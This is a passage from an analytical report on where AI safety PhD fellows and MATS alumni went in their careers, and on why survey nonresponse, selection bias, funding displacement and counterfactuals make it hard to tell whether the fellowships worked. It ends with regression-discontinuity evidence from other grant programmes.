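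This base rate also omits some graduates. The Taulbee Survey's response rate among American institutions has averaged 73% over the years, according to the National Academies' *Pathways to Doctoral Degrees in Computing* (2025). Departments that respond often don't know where their graduates went. In 2025 they could not give a type of job for 578 of 2,093 American computing PhDs.

The AI Index also covers few people, counting 442 new AI PhDs in academia, industry or government in 2024. Fortune's *AI companies court AI PhDs with huge pay packages* (2025) used a much broader definition of an AI-relevant degree and counted 4,854 American graduates in the 2022 data. The private-sector share is similar under both definitions, and Fortune put it at 70% in 2023.

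A different method gives a lower industry share. *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* (Miserocchi, Noray and Wu, 2026) followed about 150,000 people worldwide by matching computer science conference authors with their online professional profiles. Three years after finishing a PhD, 39% of the 2005 graduates were in industry, compared with 53% of the 2020 graduates. The sample covers all of computer science, and people may have left their first job within the three years.

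| Group | When measured | Industry | Academia |
|---|---|---|---|
| New AI PhDs, US and Canada | 2011 | 40.9% | 41.6% |
| New AI PhDs, US and Canada | 2022 | 70.7% | 20.0% |
| New AI PhDs, US and Canada | 2024 | 62.8% | 31.6% |
| All new computing PhDs, US, job known | 2025 | 61.7% | 32.2% |
| Published computer science PhDs of 2020, worldwide | Three years after graduation | 53% | 47% |
| The 20 fellows with a known job | Various dates, mostly 2024 to 2026 | 35% | 50% |

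The remaining 15% of fellows are the three at safety non-profits, which hardly appear in the general statistics. Counting those three as industry would bring industry's share of the fellows to half.

If the fellows had followed the 2024 pattern for AI PhDs, about six of the 20 would be academics. Chance alone would produce ten or more academics about 7% of the time, so the difference is suggestive at best. The comparison is also between the fellows' latest jobs and other AI PhDs' first jobs.

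The missing fellows are a more serious problem, because universities list their staff and companies mostly don't. People who leave universities also publish less, so they are harder to find through papers. Miserocchi and colleagues compared researchers who moved to a top technology firm with others who took a tenure-track job, which can lead to a permanent professorship. Five years after the move, the first group's paper output had fallen by roughly 57% relative to the second's. Tracing fellows through papers and staff pages will therefore overestimate the share who are academics.

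Comparing how many became professors avoids the problem. Eight fellows are known to be professors: Raghunathan, Maddison, Ilyas, Lydia T. Liu, Jagadeesan, Tan, Casper and Jin. They make up 16% of all 51 fellows, even if every untraced fellow and current student is counted as a non-professor. Among the 2020 graduates whom Miserocchi and colleagues followed, 15% were on the tenure track after three years. The fellows have therefore become professors at least as often as other published computer scientists, and probably more often. This is little evidence that the fellowships helped, since Open Philanthropy selected people for academic excellence.

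### Why companies attract researchers

The best evidence on pay comes from Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026), in *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*. They linked a large database of academic papers to US Census Bureau records of people's employers and earnings to follow 42,000 AI researchers from 2001 to 2021. They counted someone as an AI researcher if that person had published more in AI or a neighbouring topic than in any other field. Because the records come from employers, researchers stay in the data even if they stop publishing.

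Between 2001 and 2019, the share of these researchers working in industry rose from 48% to 68%. Pay at the top rose much faster in industry than in universities. From 2001 to 2021, annual earnings in 2015 dollars rose from $595,000 to $1.94 million for the top 1% in industry, and from $301,000 to $392,000 for the top 1% in universities. The 2021 gap of about $1.5 million is, if anything, an underestimate, because the records leave out unexercised stock options.

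Few new PhDs will earn anything like that. The averages for 2011 to 2021 are closer to the choice they face. Men earned about $158,000 in industry and $93,000 in universities, while women earned about $113,000 and $77,000. Even these averages exaggerate the gap for someone who could become a professor, because the university figures include some PhD students and part-time teachers.

Akcigit and colleagues compared researchers who left a university for industry with similar researchers who moved to another university. This comparison is fairer because both groups were willing to move. Those who went to industry ended up earning 63% more. For scientists in general, the premium was 23%.

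About 70% of those who left for industry were still there five years later. That is a high rate, but a fellow who joins a company has not necessarily left academic research for good. Some people work in both, which a count with one destination per person can't capture. Chris Maddison, for example, has ties to both the University of Toronto and DeepMind. A growing share of AI academics' income comes from second jobs, and the true share is higher than the records show because most consulting goes unrecorded.

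Computing power also attracts AI PhDs to industry. Training a large model requires thousands of specialised chips, huge datasets and engineers to keep everything running, all paid for before there is any result. A company can spread that cost over its products, while a university has to raise the money through grants. In 2023, industry produced 51 notable machine learning models, academia produced 15, and collaborations between them produced another 21, according to Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024*.

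The timing of the moves fits the idea that access to computing power drew researchers to industry. In 2017 researchers at Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which keep improving as developers add data and chips. From then on, the rate at which AI researchers under 40 left universities for large, long-established firms rose from 2.6% to 3.8% a year. The rate for smaller or younger firms did not change. Akcigit and colleagues argue that the big firms had the data, chips and money to exploit the new design.

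However, the timing can't separate the effect of computing from that of pay, because the same firms were offering more of both. The data also stop in 2021, before ChatGPT was released, when the labs that matter most for these fellows were a small part of the market the study describes. OpenAI and Anthropic would not count as long-established firms in the study, because those must be at least 20 years old and have at least 1,000 employees.

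Defenders of lab safety jobs cite access to the models first, and that access attracts even people who don't want to build a model. *AI加速了科学，也在掏空大学* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿, reports that Anca Dragan, a Berkeley professor who advised the 2022 fellow Cassidy Laidlaw, said when she joined Google DeepMind that she needed the data, computing and budget that frontier safety research requires.

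Some safety work exists only inside the frontier labs. In late 2025 the training programme MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in the field. The interviewees distinguished research, which tests new safety ideas, from implementation, which puts those ideas into a product. An engineer working on implementation might have to make a model refuse more harmful requests without making it worse at coding or following instructions. Nobody can learn to do that outside the labs, which tend to fill these posts with engineers they already employ. A frontier lab can therefore attract safety researchers for the same reason it attracts everyone else, and they may not have to change subject to move there.

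Companies also recruit earlier and faster than universities. A university usually hires professors once a year, after months of applications and interviews, and many candidates first spend a year or more as postdocs. A company can make an offer at any time of year to someone who hasn't graduated. In 2024, one MATS alumnus said they were about to join Anthropic as a safety researcher and pause their PhD "for the foreseeable future".

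Miserocchi and colleagues measured how strongly companies react to a single sign of talent. They compared people whose first paper at ICLR, a leading AI conference, was accepted with similar people whose paper had similar scores but was not. They could do this because ICLR publishes every submission, even rejected ones, with the referees' scores, and because good papers are often rejected through bad luck. When another top conference had a second editor handle some of its papers in 2014, about 60% of those accepted the first time were rejected the second time.

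The study covered about 18,000 first-time authors. For those not already at one of six big technology firms, having a paper accepted at the conference raised the chance of working at one by about three percentage points after a year, and by 4.5 to 6.7 points over the next two years. The effect was largest for students and postdocs, who also became ten points more likely to join one of the conference's corporate sponsors within three years. Among students, acceptance made men more likely to join the big firms and women more likely to take tenure-track jobs.

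The right base rate for the fellows depends on their publication records. Someone who wins a competitive AI fellowship probably has more conference papers than the average graduate, and in this study each AI paper published before the PhD was associated with a 0.7-point higher chance of starting at a top firm. Papers in other areas of computer science were associated with academic jobs instead. The fellows' academic share would therefore look more unusual beside that of AI students with similar publication records than it does in the table above. No such comparison exists, and its result would still depend on where the 26 missing fellows are.

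### What short programmes report

Several programmes that last only months report much higher shares of alumni doing safety work than anyone could show for the PhD fellows. In 2024, MATS, which pairs newcomers with experienced researchers, surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, which ran from the winter of 2021–22 to the summer of 2023. Of the 72 who answered, 78% were doing alignment work.

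But the 72 were only 46% of the alumni, and what the other 54% were doing is unknown. The true share is

(0.46 × 0.78) + (0.54 × *x*)

where *x* is the share of the people who did not answer who do alignment work. The first part comes to 36%. If *x* is zero, the total stays at 36%. If everyone who ignored the survey does alignment work, it is 90%. If half of them do, it is 63%.

People who have left a field have less reason to answer a survey about it, so the true figure is probably below 78%. The survey doesn't show how far below, and busy researchers at labs might also have ignored the email.

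The same calculation works for the other groups in this comparison.

| Group and outcome | Share with a known answer | Result among those known | Lowest possible | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS alumni doing alignment work, 2024 | 46% | 78% | 36% | 90% |
| PhD fellows doing safety research, narrow definition | 39% | 50% | 20% | 80% |
| US computing PhDs entering industry, 2025 | 72% | 62% | 45% | 72% |

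The ranges for MATS and the PhD fellows overlap so much that either group could have the higher rate. The range for other AI PhDs is narrower because universities know what most of their graduates went on to do.

The result also depends on what counts as alignment work. The 78% consists of 49% who had a job or internship in alignment or control (keeping AI systems from doing harm even if they are misaligned) and 29% who were doing alignment research independently. An independent researcher may be producing excellent work on a grant, or may be between jobs. If we count only people with a job or internship, the possible range falls to between 23% and 77%.

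Alumni also chose their own labels, and only one respondent (1.4%) chose capabilities work. MATS later added two alumni who answered too late for the statistics, and published how all three described their jobs. One was on Anthropic's pretraining team, which handles the first and largest stage of building a language model. Another was doing "alignment and pretraining" there. The third was at an incubator for AI safety start-ups, which many people would call safety work.

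MATS has since grown a lot. In its call for applications for summer 2026, it reported 446 fellows so far, with about 80% of alumni working directly in AI safety or security and around 10% having co-founded AI safety start-ups. MATS doesn't explain in the call who it counted or how, and it wrote the call to attract applicants. "AI safety or security" is also a wider category than the one in the 2024 survey, so the rise from 78% to 80% doesn't show a trend.

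A further MATS alumni survey, from the third quarter of 2025, had 123 respondents. Engaged and successful alumni were the most likely to answer, according to an analysis on a MATS selection-research page. The page's table shows between 83% and 100% of each group at AI safety organisations, but its written summary gives 50% to 80% or more. Neither version is much use as a base rate, because some groups had as few as four respondents.

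Looking people up avoids the problem of low survey response rates. One researcher checked the public profiles of 647 people from nine safety fellowships, including programmes in policy and journalism, and estimated that about 80% worked in AI safety. The researcher also estimated that about 4.5%, or around 30 people, worked at frontier labs, excluding those explicitly on safety teams.

The researcher said the project had no formal definition of working in AI safety and classified people by eye, partly using AI tools, and called the results a rough guide. The profiles included people still on a fellowship, who had had little chance to leave the field. A third of the profiles, 218, came from MATS, so some of the same people are probably counted in both figures, which partly explains the close match with MATS's own 80%.

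The dataset is more reliable on how many people do more than one fellowship. About 12% had done another before the one on record, and 11% did another afterwards. A second fellowship is a sensible next step for some people, but others may use it to stay in the field without finding a job there. Both groups count as successes if the measure is how many people are "in AI safety".

### Why months and years are hard to compare

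The PhD fellows and MATS participants started at different stages of their education. Among the MATS alumni who answered in 2024, the highest qualification was a bachelor's degree for 40%, a master's for 40% and a PhD for 20%. The PhD fellows were all studying for a doctorate or about to begin one. MATS alumni therefore range from several years younger than a typical PhD graduate to several years older. Most of them could not yet have become professors, so a low academic share among them would not show how many wanted academic careers.

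The groups differ even more in their earlier commitment to AI safety. Everyone who applies to MATS is applying to work on AI safety, security or a closely related field. MATS alumni and FLI fellows who stay in the field had mostly chosen it before they joined those programmes, whereas an early Open Philanthropy fellow who now does safety research is more likely to have entered the field after receiving the fellowship.

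Differences in follow-up time may distort the comparison most. When the 2024 survey went out, the newest MATS alumni had finished less than a year earlier and the oldest a little over two years earlier. Open Philanthropy's first fellows won their awards eight years ago. Suppose two programmes each start with 100 safety researchers, and 10% of those remaining leave the field each year. A survey of one programme after one year would show 90 still in the field, while a survey of the other after eight years would show 43. The first programme would appear to retain about twice as many researchers, even though people leave both at the same rate.

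Fellows on a long programme can also wait longer before deciding whether to stay in safety research. A fellow in the third year of an FLI-funded doctorate does safety research because the funding requires it, so that work is weak evidence of what the fellow will do afterwards. MATS alumni have to find their next position within weeks or months. According to MATS, the autumn 2026 programme lasts ten weeks, although in earlier rounds about three-quarters of participants continued for another six to 12 months, fully funded.

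Employers learn different things about a candidate from a PhD than from a short safety programme. The people MATS interviewed in late 2025 said that safety organisations lack senior staff to supervise beginners, so they hire those who need little help. They trust a recommendation from a colleague who has worked with the candidate more than they trust degrees, interviews or papers. A short fellowship with a well-known mentor can supply that recommendation. But some of those interviewed thought three months was too short to tell an independent researcher from one who does well only under close supervision. Five years of doctoral research should show the difference, provided someone in the field follows the candidate's work.

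Some people do both a PhD and a short safety programme, so the two are not strictly alternatives. One respondent to the 2024 survey had gone back to a PhD at Imperial College London and was trying to turn a MATS project into a thesis. If that student becomes a safety researcher, both MATS and the PhD's funder can count that career as their own success.

The closest comparison would be between MATS alumni and fellows who were already committed to safety research when they won their awards, with both groups measured the same number of years after their programme ended. Few fellows fit that description so far. In the later classes, ten fellows who began close to safety research have recent records clear enough to judge, and all ten were still doing safety research at the time of their latest record. That is higher than MATS's 78%, but MATS sent its survey to everyone, including people who had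 left the field, whereas fellows who left are harder to find.

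## Why good outcomes do not show that the money worked

Finding all 51 fellows would show where they went, but not whether the fellowships affected their careers. That depends on what the same people would have done without the award (the counterfactual), which nobody can observe.

Funders choose the applicants they expect to do well, so fellows and rejected applicants would probably have had different careers even if nobody had received any money. A difference between the two groups' careers is therefore not enough to show that the money worked.

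### Effect and selection bias

Economists approach this problem by giving each person two possible outcomes. Let Y₁ be 1 if an applicant would end up in safety research with the fellowship, and 0 if not. Let Y₀ be the corresponding outcome without the fellowship. The effect on that applicant is Y₁ − Y₀. This is 1 for someone who does safety research only because of the award, 0 for someone whose outcome would be the same either way, and −1 for someone the award steers away from safety research.

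Neither retention nor entry measures this effect. Ana, the invented fellow who moved from image classifiers to tests for deception, counts as entry. If the release of ChatGPT would have drawn her into the field anyway, her outcome is 1 with or without the fellowship, so the fellowship had no effect on her. A fellow who did alignment research throughout counts as retention, but the effect is 1 if that person would otherwise have run out of money and gone into finance.

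A researcher who traces everyone sees Y₁ for the fellows and Y₀ for the rejected applicants, so the gap between the groups is

observed gap = (average Y₁ of fellows) − (average Y₀ of rejected applicants)

Subtracting and then adding the average Y₀ of the fellows leaves the total unchanged but splits it into two parts:

observed gap = [(average Y₁ of fellows) − (average Y₀ of fellows)] + [(average Y₀ of fellows) − (average Y₀ of rejected applicants)]

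The first bracket is the fellowship's effect on the fellows. The second is selection bias, the part of the gap that would have existed even if the funder had picked the same people and paid them nothing.

*The Experimental Ideal*, a draft textbook chapter by the economists Joshua Angrist and Jörn-Steffen Pischke, derives the same equation for hospital patients. In a 2005 American survey, people rated their health from 1 (excellent) to 5 (poor). The 7,774 who had spent a night in hospital during the past year averaged 2.79, compared with 2.07 for the 90,049 who had not. The patients' worse health is probably due to people going to hospital because they are ill, rather than to hospitals making them sicker. This selection bias could hide a real benefit from hospital care.

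With fellowships, the bias probably exaggerates the benefit instead. Open Philanthropy selected for interest in the long-term effects of AI, and eight of its 11 fellows in 2022 were already working on or close to alignment. But it also selected for academic excellence, and the strongest students get the best offers from companies. If those offers mattered more than the fellows' existing interest, the rejected applicants would have been more likely than the fellows to do safety research without funding, and simply comparing the two groups would understate the benefit. Neither funder appears to have published where its rejected applicants went.

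### What an extra researcher costs

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60% of fellows end up in safety research, that 50% of the same people would have done so anyway, and that 20% of rejected applicants do. The observed gap is 40 percentage points:

60 − 20 = (60 − 50) + (50 − 20) = 10 + 30

The fellowship is responsible for ten of those points, and the other 30 are selection bias.

The difference greatly changes the estimated cost per extra safety researcher. The awards on Open Philanthropy's list add up to $8.71 million for 41 fellows. In this example, the true effect is about four extra researchers, at $2.1 million each. Someone who took the whole 40-point gap as the effect would conclude that there were about 16, at $0.53 million each.

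The table keeps the 60% fixed and varies the share who would have done safety research anyway.

| Would have done safety research anyway | Effect, in percentage points | Extra researchers | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40 | 16.4 | $0.53 million |
| 40% | 20 | 8.2 | $1.06 million |
| 50% | 10 | 4.1 | $2.12 million |
| 55% | 5 | 2.05 | $4.25 million |
| 60% | 0 | 0 | No finite cost |

When the funding's effect is small, a small error in the counterfactual estimate greatly changes the cost per additional good outcome. If 60% of fellows have good outcomes, raising the estimate of how many would have had them without funding from 50% to 55% halves the effect and doubles that cost. Tracing the fellows more carefully would improve the 60% figure but not the 50% figure, because nobody can observe what they would have done without the funding.

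The $8.71 million is uncertain too. Using Good Ventures' higher figure for the class of 2021 would raise the cost of each extra researcher from $2.1 million to $2.2 million.

Open Philanthropy also doesn't make clear whether its $1.84 million for the class of 2022 includes the Future of Life Institute (FLI)'s half of the cost of the five shared fellows. If that half is excluded, and all 11 fellows cost about the same, FLI paid roughly another $540,000. With both corrections, each extra researcher costs about $2.3 million. The accounting problems therefore change the cost per extra researcher by about a tenth, much less than the fourfold change from replacing the naive effect with the true one.

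Counting extra researchers also doesn't distinguish people who would never have entered the field without a fellowship from people who would have entered it later. Asya Bergal, who posted Open Philanthropy's 2021 call and now funds training and community programmes at Coefficient Giving, collected accounts of how people entered the field in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*. One contributor wrote, "I probably would've eventually found my way into AI governance work regardless", but said that a grant and a fellowship had made them useful much sooner. If an award brings someone into safety research two years early, a count during those two years includes one extra researcher and a later count includes none. The funder has paid for two extra years of research, which may be well worth having but is much less than a career of it.

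### Ways a fellowship could change a career

A fellowship gives a student more than money, and its different effects would leave different evidence. In *Training across the academy*, Graddy-Reed, Lanahan and D'Agostino (2021) surveyed winners of the US National Science Foundation's (NSF) Graduate Research Fellowship, which pays for three years of a doctorate. They also surveyed the winners' advisers and people who received an "honorable mention", which is public recognition without money. Asked an open question about the programme, 63% described benefits, 31% were neutral and 7% described drawbacks. Respondents can't observe what would have happened otherwise, so their answers are better for suggesting how a fellowship works than for measuring how well it works.

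Most basically, funding might lead someone to start a PhD who would otherwise have taken a job. A funder could test this by comparing how many winners and near-winners (the applicants ranked just below them) enrolled, or by checking whether the mix of people who enrol changes when a new fellowship opens. *If you fund them, will they come?* (Ecton, Bennett and colleagues, 2021) examines this kind of question for a fellowship programme and the racial and ethnic diversity of PhD students.

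The effect of a fellowship depends partly on when it is awarded. The anthropologist John Hawks argues in *How the NSF Graduate Research Fellowship is slowly turning into a dissertation grant* that an award to a final-year undergraduate can draw them into science from another field, while an award in the second year of graduate school ties the student more closely to the mentor who helped with the proposal. Open Philanthropy often funded people too late to affect whether they started a PhD. Adam Gleave was in his fifth year when it funded him, and even the fellows it called "incoming" students already had a university and in some cases a supervisor. FLI is more likely to have influenced whether people started, because it refunds shortlisted applicants' fees for applying to PhD programmes.

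A fellowship could also change what a student works on. Open Philanthropy accepted any topic within AI, so its fellows moved towards safety only if they wanted to. To test for this change, a funder could ask readers to compare every applicant's original proposal with their papers from several years later, without telling the readers who won. If winners had moved towards safety more than near-winners, the award probably helped. If a funder requires fellows to work on a particular topic, the comparison has to use papers written after the funding ends. The Cooperative AI Foundation, for example, renews its PhD fellowship each year only if the student continues to work on cooperative AI.

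A student's topic and independence are related, but a fellowship can change one without the other. In 2018, 36% of American PhD students in science and engineering supported themselves as research assistants and 21% as teaching assistants, according to survey figures that Graddy-Reed and colleagues cite. A fellowship frees a student from these duties, even if their topic stays the same. Teaching records would show some of this effect, as would the acknowledgements in papers, where researchers name the grants that funded the work.

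Independence is not always good for a beginner. One NSF fellow called the award "key in allowing me to choose my own research directions". Another felt isolated, because the department did not support the proposal and the fellows had no network. Research assistants learn to do research by working on parts of an adviser's project, from reviewing earlier papers to analysing results. A student who leaves that arrangement too early may have an interesting topic but lack the skill to work on it.

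Open Philanthropy held gatherings partly to create the network that this NSF fellow lacked. If the gatherings worked, fellows should have written more papers together after the award than before, and more than near-winners wrote together. Three members of FLI's class of 2022 wrote a paper together, but people with the same interests in a small field tend to meet anyway. One of the three, Usman Anwar, already shared an adviser at Cambridge with Lauro Langosco, another 2022 fellow, when they won their awards.

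Fellows also influence people outside the programme, and that influence is even harder to attribute to the funding. Max Nadeau now works on technical AI safety grants at Coefficient Giving. According to Bergal's post, he picked up practical machine learning skills as an undergraduate through Stephen Casper, another of the three. This seems to have happened before a workshop that Nadeau attended in 2022, the year of Casper's award. Casper may have had a large effect on Nadeau's career, but FLI's money probably did not.

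The effect of prestige is easier to separate from that of money, because honorable mentions carry prestige but no funding. One person with an honorable mention told Graddy-Reed and colleagues that it increased their confidence in their ideas, while another said the programme had little impact apart from the time spent applying. Open Philanthropy could have tested the effect of prestige by publicly naming some runners-up.

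The fellowship might also lend prestige to AI safety as a subject. If a hard-to-win fellowship makes the subject look like respectable computer science, students who never applied may take it up, and departments may hire people who work on it. A comparison of winners and near-winners would miss this effect, because both groups would benefit. A researcher would have to follow whole departments to detect it.

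Finally, an award can encourage someone to take a new career seriously. In 2023, Coefficient Giving asked people who worked, or seemed likely to work, on global catastrophic risks to list the four most important influences on their careers. Of 329 people, 25% named a university group and 20% named 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice. Fourteen people named Open Philanthropy.

The AI Fellowship does not appear among the influences that Bergal lists, the least common of which had five mentions. This is weak evidence against the fellowship, because it had only 41 fellows and some of them may have written "Open Philanthropy" instead. The survey focused on people who were in the field or likely to enter it, so it could not measure how many others received the same encouragement and went elsewhere. A better test would be to ask all applicants about their career plans before the funder's decision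 and again a year later.

### When the money pays for someone else

Many fellows would have had funding without the fellowship. When an outside award replaces money a student would have received anyway, the university or adviser can spend the savings on something else. This is called displacement, and some universities require it. Under Harvard Griffin GSAS's *Fellowships and External Awards*, students are to accept outside awards in place of Harvard funding, which frees Harvard's money for other students. Under Yale's *External Fellowships and Combined Award Policy*, an outside fellowship that supports a stipend replaces Yale's stipend.

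Universities usually let fellowship winners keep a little extra money to encourage students to apply. Columbia GSAS's *External Fellowship Policy* offers some students a "top-off" of $6,000. Penn Engineering's *PhD Fellowship Policies (External)* gives students with a qualifying award a one-time $3,000.

Suppose a Penn Engineering student who would have received a stipend of $38,000 a year (an invented figure) instead wins Open Philanthropy's award for five years. The stipend rises to $40,000 a year, which adds $10,000 over the five years. With the school's $3,000 supplement and Open Philanthropy's $50,000 for research expenses, the student gains $63,000. The university or adviser who would have paid the old stipend saves $190,000, less the $3,000 supplement. About three-quarters of the $250,000 that Open Philanthropy provides for the stipend and research expenses therefore goes to the university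 or adviser, as does all the money for tuition.

That money can still be useful, but its effect depends on who saves it. An adviser who works on AI safety might use it to take on a second safety student. The fellowship would then have added a safety researcher without changing the fellow's career, and a study that followed only the fellows would find no effect. A department might instead spend the savings on a student who works on database performance. The money could also go to a near-winner at the same university, which would make the fellowship look less effective in a comparison of fellows with near-winners.

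The 2021 call that Bergal posted was open to students who already had funding. Including them makes sense if Open Philanthropy mainly wanted to build a community, but it makes it very likely that some of the fellowship money replaced other funding.

The Future of Life Institute requires existing PhD students to lack funding for existential safety research, but students with funding for other research appear to qualify. If an adviser is paying a student to work on image recognition, for example, the award would both replace the adviser's money and change the student's topic. The rule also doesn't cover people about to start a PhD, who may have offers of funding from the universities that admit them.

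The Cooperative AI Foundation limits displacement more directly. In its 2024 call, it offered up to $40,000 a year for living costs, but students who already had a stipend could get only a top-up to that amount. A student with $30,000 from an adviser would get $10,000, and the foundation could use the other $30,000 elsewhere. But that student would still depend on the adviser's grant. A fellowship has to replace the grant to free the student from it, and that causes some displacement.

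The funders may have displaced each other, too. FLI and Open Philanthropy chose the same five people in 2022. If either had withdrawn, the other could have paid the full cost, and the five students would have noticed no difference. In that case, neither funder can claim the whole effect on the students' careers. The effect of each funder's half depends on how the other used the money it saved.

### The 2019 argument about scholarships

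Many of these points came up in November 2019, when anon-a posted *AI safety scholarships look worth-funding* on the Effective Altruism Forum. The post proposed up to three PhD scholarships a year for students who wanted to work on AI safety. Funders were already supporting master's students, independent researchers and others early in their careers, and anon-a thought that safety-minded PhD students were not much weaker on average than these groups. Students who brought their own money could also negotiate for the best supervisor, the best university and the most freedom.

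The main objection was that good candidates rarely lack funding. The commenter who raised it was uncertain, but also doubted that a scholarship would give students much freedom, since even those with their own money usually need a topic that excites their supervisor. The commenter suggested that Open Philanthropy's fellowship "might be mostly trying to buy prestige for safety". The other people funders supported were less likely than PhD students to have another source of money.

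Anon-a replied that the students would choose supervisors who were already interested in safety. Anon-a thought the relevant comparison was the value of funding one more unfunded person. Anon-a also argued that a PhD student needed less supervision than an independent researcher, produced more respectable work and was more likely to stay in the field.

That is the right comparison, but a funder has to find the unfunded person first. Suppose nine in ten scholarship winners would have had funding anyway, and each scholarship costs $250,000. The funder then spends $2.5 million for every student who needed the money, minus the value of any good the displaced funding does. Accepting only students without funding would avoid this extra spending, but might select weaker students. Anon-a anticipated that problem and suggested requiring a place at a top-ten university. Students with such places are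 the least likely to be short of money, so the two requirements together might leave very few candidates.

Another commenter estimated that only about 15% of the impact of doctoral scholarships at the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre, came from the funding. The commenter who doubted the need for scholarships still thought they could be very valuable if they freed up students' time, for instance by letting them live closer to work. Catherine Olsson, who had corrected anon-a about Open Philanthropy's fellows, also said that anon-a needed much more evidence to claim that a large pool of students was nearly as strong on average as a selected group within it. Anon-a maintained that safety students at good universities were about as strong as the other people receiving grants.

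Funding has become less secure since 2019. According to Grant Witness (2026), the NSF excluded second-year graduate students from its 2026 fellowship competition and began rejecting some applications without peer review. UMass' *Graduate Student Fellowships and Grants* reports that the university had to find replacement money for 48 graduate students after faculty grants were cancelled. AI students may have suffered less, because the NSF favoured AI and quantum science when it added 500 fellowships in 2025. But Open Philanthropy had made all of its awards by 2022, before these changes, so the objection still applies to its fellows.

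### When a faster career is a bad result

So far we have treated a fellowship's effect as the number of safety researchers it adds. But a fellowship may also help people who do capabilities work, by getting them through a PhD sooner or making them more attractive to employers. A funder who believes that faster AI progress is dangerous may count this help as harm.

In the LessWrong comments on *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, one reader worried that programmes meant to produce safety researchers also supply people to capabilities teams. Another replied with an example using invented numbers. If the world has 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, and a programme adds 500 to each group, the ratio of capabilities to safety researchers improves from 10:1 to 7:1, even though half of the programme's graduates went into capabilities work.

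The ratio is the right measure if dangerous AI arrives after a fixed amount of capabilities work. The extra 500 capabilities researchers make it arrive about 5% sooner, but safety researchers are doing 50% more work each year, so by the time it arrives they have done about 43% more than they otherwise would have. The argument is weaker if the lost time was also needed for something extra researchers can't speed up, such as passing laws. It also depends on safety research not making AI more capable, and a third commenter thought some alignment work does.

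A commenter from MATS, the safety training programme, put the break-even point at about one new safety researcher for every 100 new capabilities researchers, though they did not think one for every ten was crazy. They said MATS alumni in safety jobs outnumber those in capabilities jobs by eight to one. Others were much more pessimistic. One argued that efforts to recruit people to work on AI risk had contributed to the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and had probably done more harm than good if the effects of those companies are included. Bergal replied that anyone who blames the recruiting for the founding of these companies should also credit it for the wider movement to reduce catastrophic risks. She expects such recruiting to speed up AI development only slightly in future, if at all, because so much money and talent now go into AI for other reasons.

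The weights a funder chooses can determine whether a fellowship looks beneficial or harmful. Suppose a fellowship adds four safety researchers and two capabilities researchers. At the MATS commenter's break-even point, the two capabilities researchers cancel out only 2% of one safety researcher's contribution. A funder who thinks each capabilities researcher does three times as much harm as a safety researcher does good would score the fellowship at 4 − 6 = −2. FLI might subtract even more, since it regards a fellow's move to a frontier lab's safety team as harmful. Open Philanthropy gave its fellows a broad mandate and did not rule out capabilities work, so it may have been willing to accept some of this risk.

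The MATS commenter's estimate was for median researchers, who were not the people Open Philanthropy was looking for. Blaming the fellowship for harm, like crediting it for good outcomes, requires estimating what would have happened without it. The obvious example for anyone who thinks it did harm is Noam Brown, who helped create OpenAI's first reasoning model. Brown had already built the poker program Libratus when he won the award, and companies would have wanted to hire him without it. The award probably didn't bring his later work forward by much, though with work that influential, even a few months could outweigh the effects on several other fellows.

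## What comparisons of winners and near-winners have found

Near-winners are the best available guide to what fellows would have done without an award. If a panel ranks 100 applicants and can fund ten, the tenth and eleventh probably differ very little in talent or commitment, and another panel might have reversed their order. If applicants who just made the cut regularly do better than those who just missed it, the award is the likely reason.

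Economists call this method regression discontinuity. It estimates how far outcomes jump at the funding line:

Y = a + τD + b(S − c) + dD(S − c) + e

Y is the later outcome, for example 1 if an applicant does safety research five years later and 0 if not. S is the panel's score, and c is the score at the funding line. D is 1 for applicants at or above the line, who receive the award, and 0 for everyone else. The terms with b and d let outcomes rise steadily with the score, at different rates below and above the line, and e covers everything else. a is the expected outcome just below the line, and τ is the jump at the line, which is the estimated effect of the award.

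Suppose 60% of all winners and 30% of all rejected applicants end up in safety research. Among rejected applicants, the share rises with application score and reaches 45% just below the funding cutoff. Among winners, it starts at 52% just above the cutoff. The estimated effect of the award at the cutoff is then seven percentage points, rather than the 30-point difference between all winners and all rejected applicants. If the award helps everyone equally, the other 23 points are selection bias.

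### When the method fails

The method assumes that outcomes would have changed smoothly across the cutoff score if nobody had received an award. This is false if some other benefit starts at the same score, or if staff can move a favoured applicant over the cutoff. A researcher who fits a straight trend to curved data can also find a jump that isn't there. Even without these problems, the result applies only to people near the cutoff, and the award may do more or less for the top-ranked applicant.

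Staff often depart from reviewers' rankings when choosing whom to fund. Ginther and Heggeness (2020), in *Administrative Discretion in Scientific Funding*, examined postdoctoral fellowships from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) between 1996 and 2008. Outside reviewers scored the applications, but staff skipped some high scorers and funded some applicants with worse scores. The agency's 27 institutes and centres each made their own decisions, and they moved money between rounds depending on the applications they received. Ginther and Heggeness conclude that regression discontinuity doesn't suit awards with this much discretion.

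Researchers can sometimes correct for skipping by comparing everyone above the line with everyone below it, funded or not, and dividing the jump in outcomes by the jump in the chance of funding. If that chance rises from 20% to 80% at the line, and the share in safety research rises by six percentage points, the effect of funding is 6 ÷ 0.6 = 10 percentage points. But this works only if staff set the line without regard to who was near it, so it too fails if they stretch the budget because they like the next few applicants.

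When near-winners find other funding, the measured difference between them and the winners shrinks. If a fellowship adds 20 percentage points to a student's chance of doing safety research, and half of the near-winners get an equally good fellowship elsewhere, the difference falls to 10 points. This is the right figure for a funder who wants to know what its own award changed for the people it chose, but it understates what fellowships can do for students who have no alternative.

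### Grants after the doctorate

Jacob and Lefgren (2011), in *The impact of NIH postdoctoral training grants on scientific productivity*, used all successful and unsuccessful applications for these NIH fellowships from 1980 to 2000. They found that a fellowship led to about one more publication over the next five years, an increase of 20%. An ordinary regression gave about the same estimate as the comparison at the funding line. However, Ginther and Heggeness later documented that staff had a lot of discretion over awards in this programme, so the difference at the funding line may partly reflect the staff's choices.

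*The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) compares the lowest-ranked winners with the highest-ranked non-winners of €250,000 grants that the main Dutch research funder gives to people who have recently finished a PhD. The cutoff is cleaner here because every winner has a higher score than every non-winner.

| Later outcome | Just above the line | Just below the line |
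|---|---|---|
| Applied for a mid-career grant | 59% | 40% |
| Won a mid-career grant | 26% | 10% |
| Full professor 10 to 16 years later | 28% | 19% |

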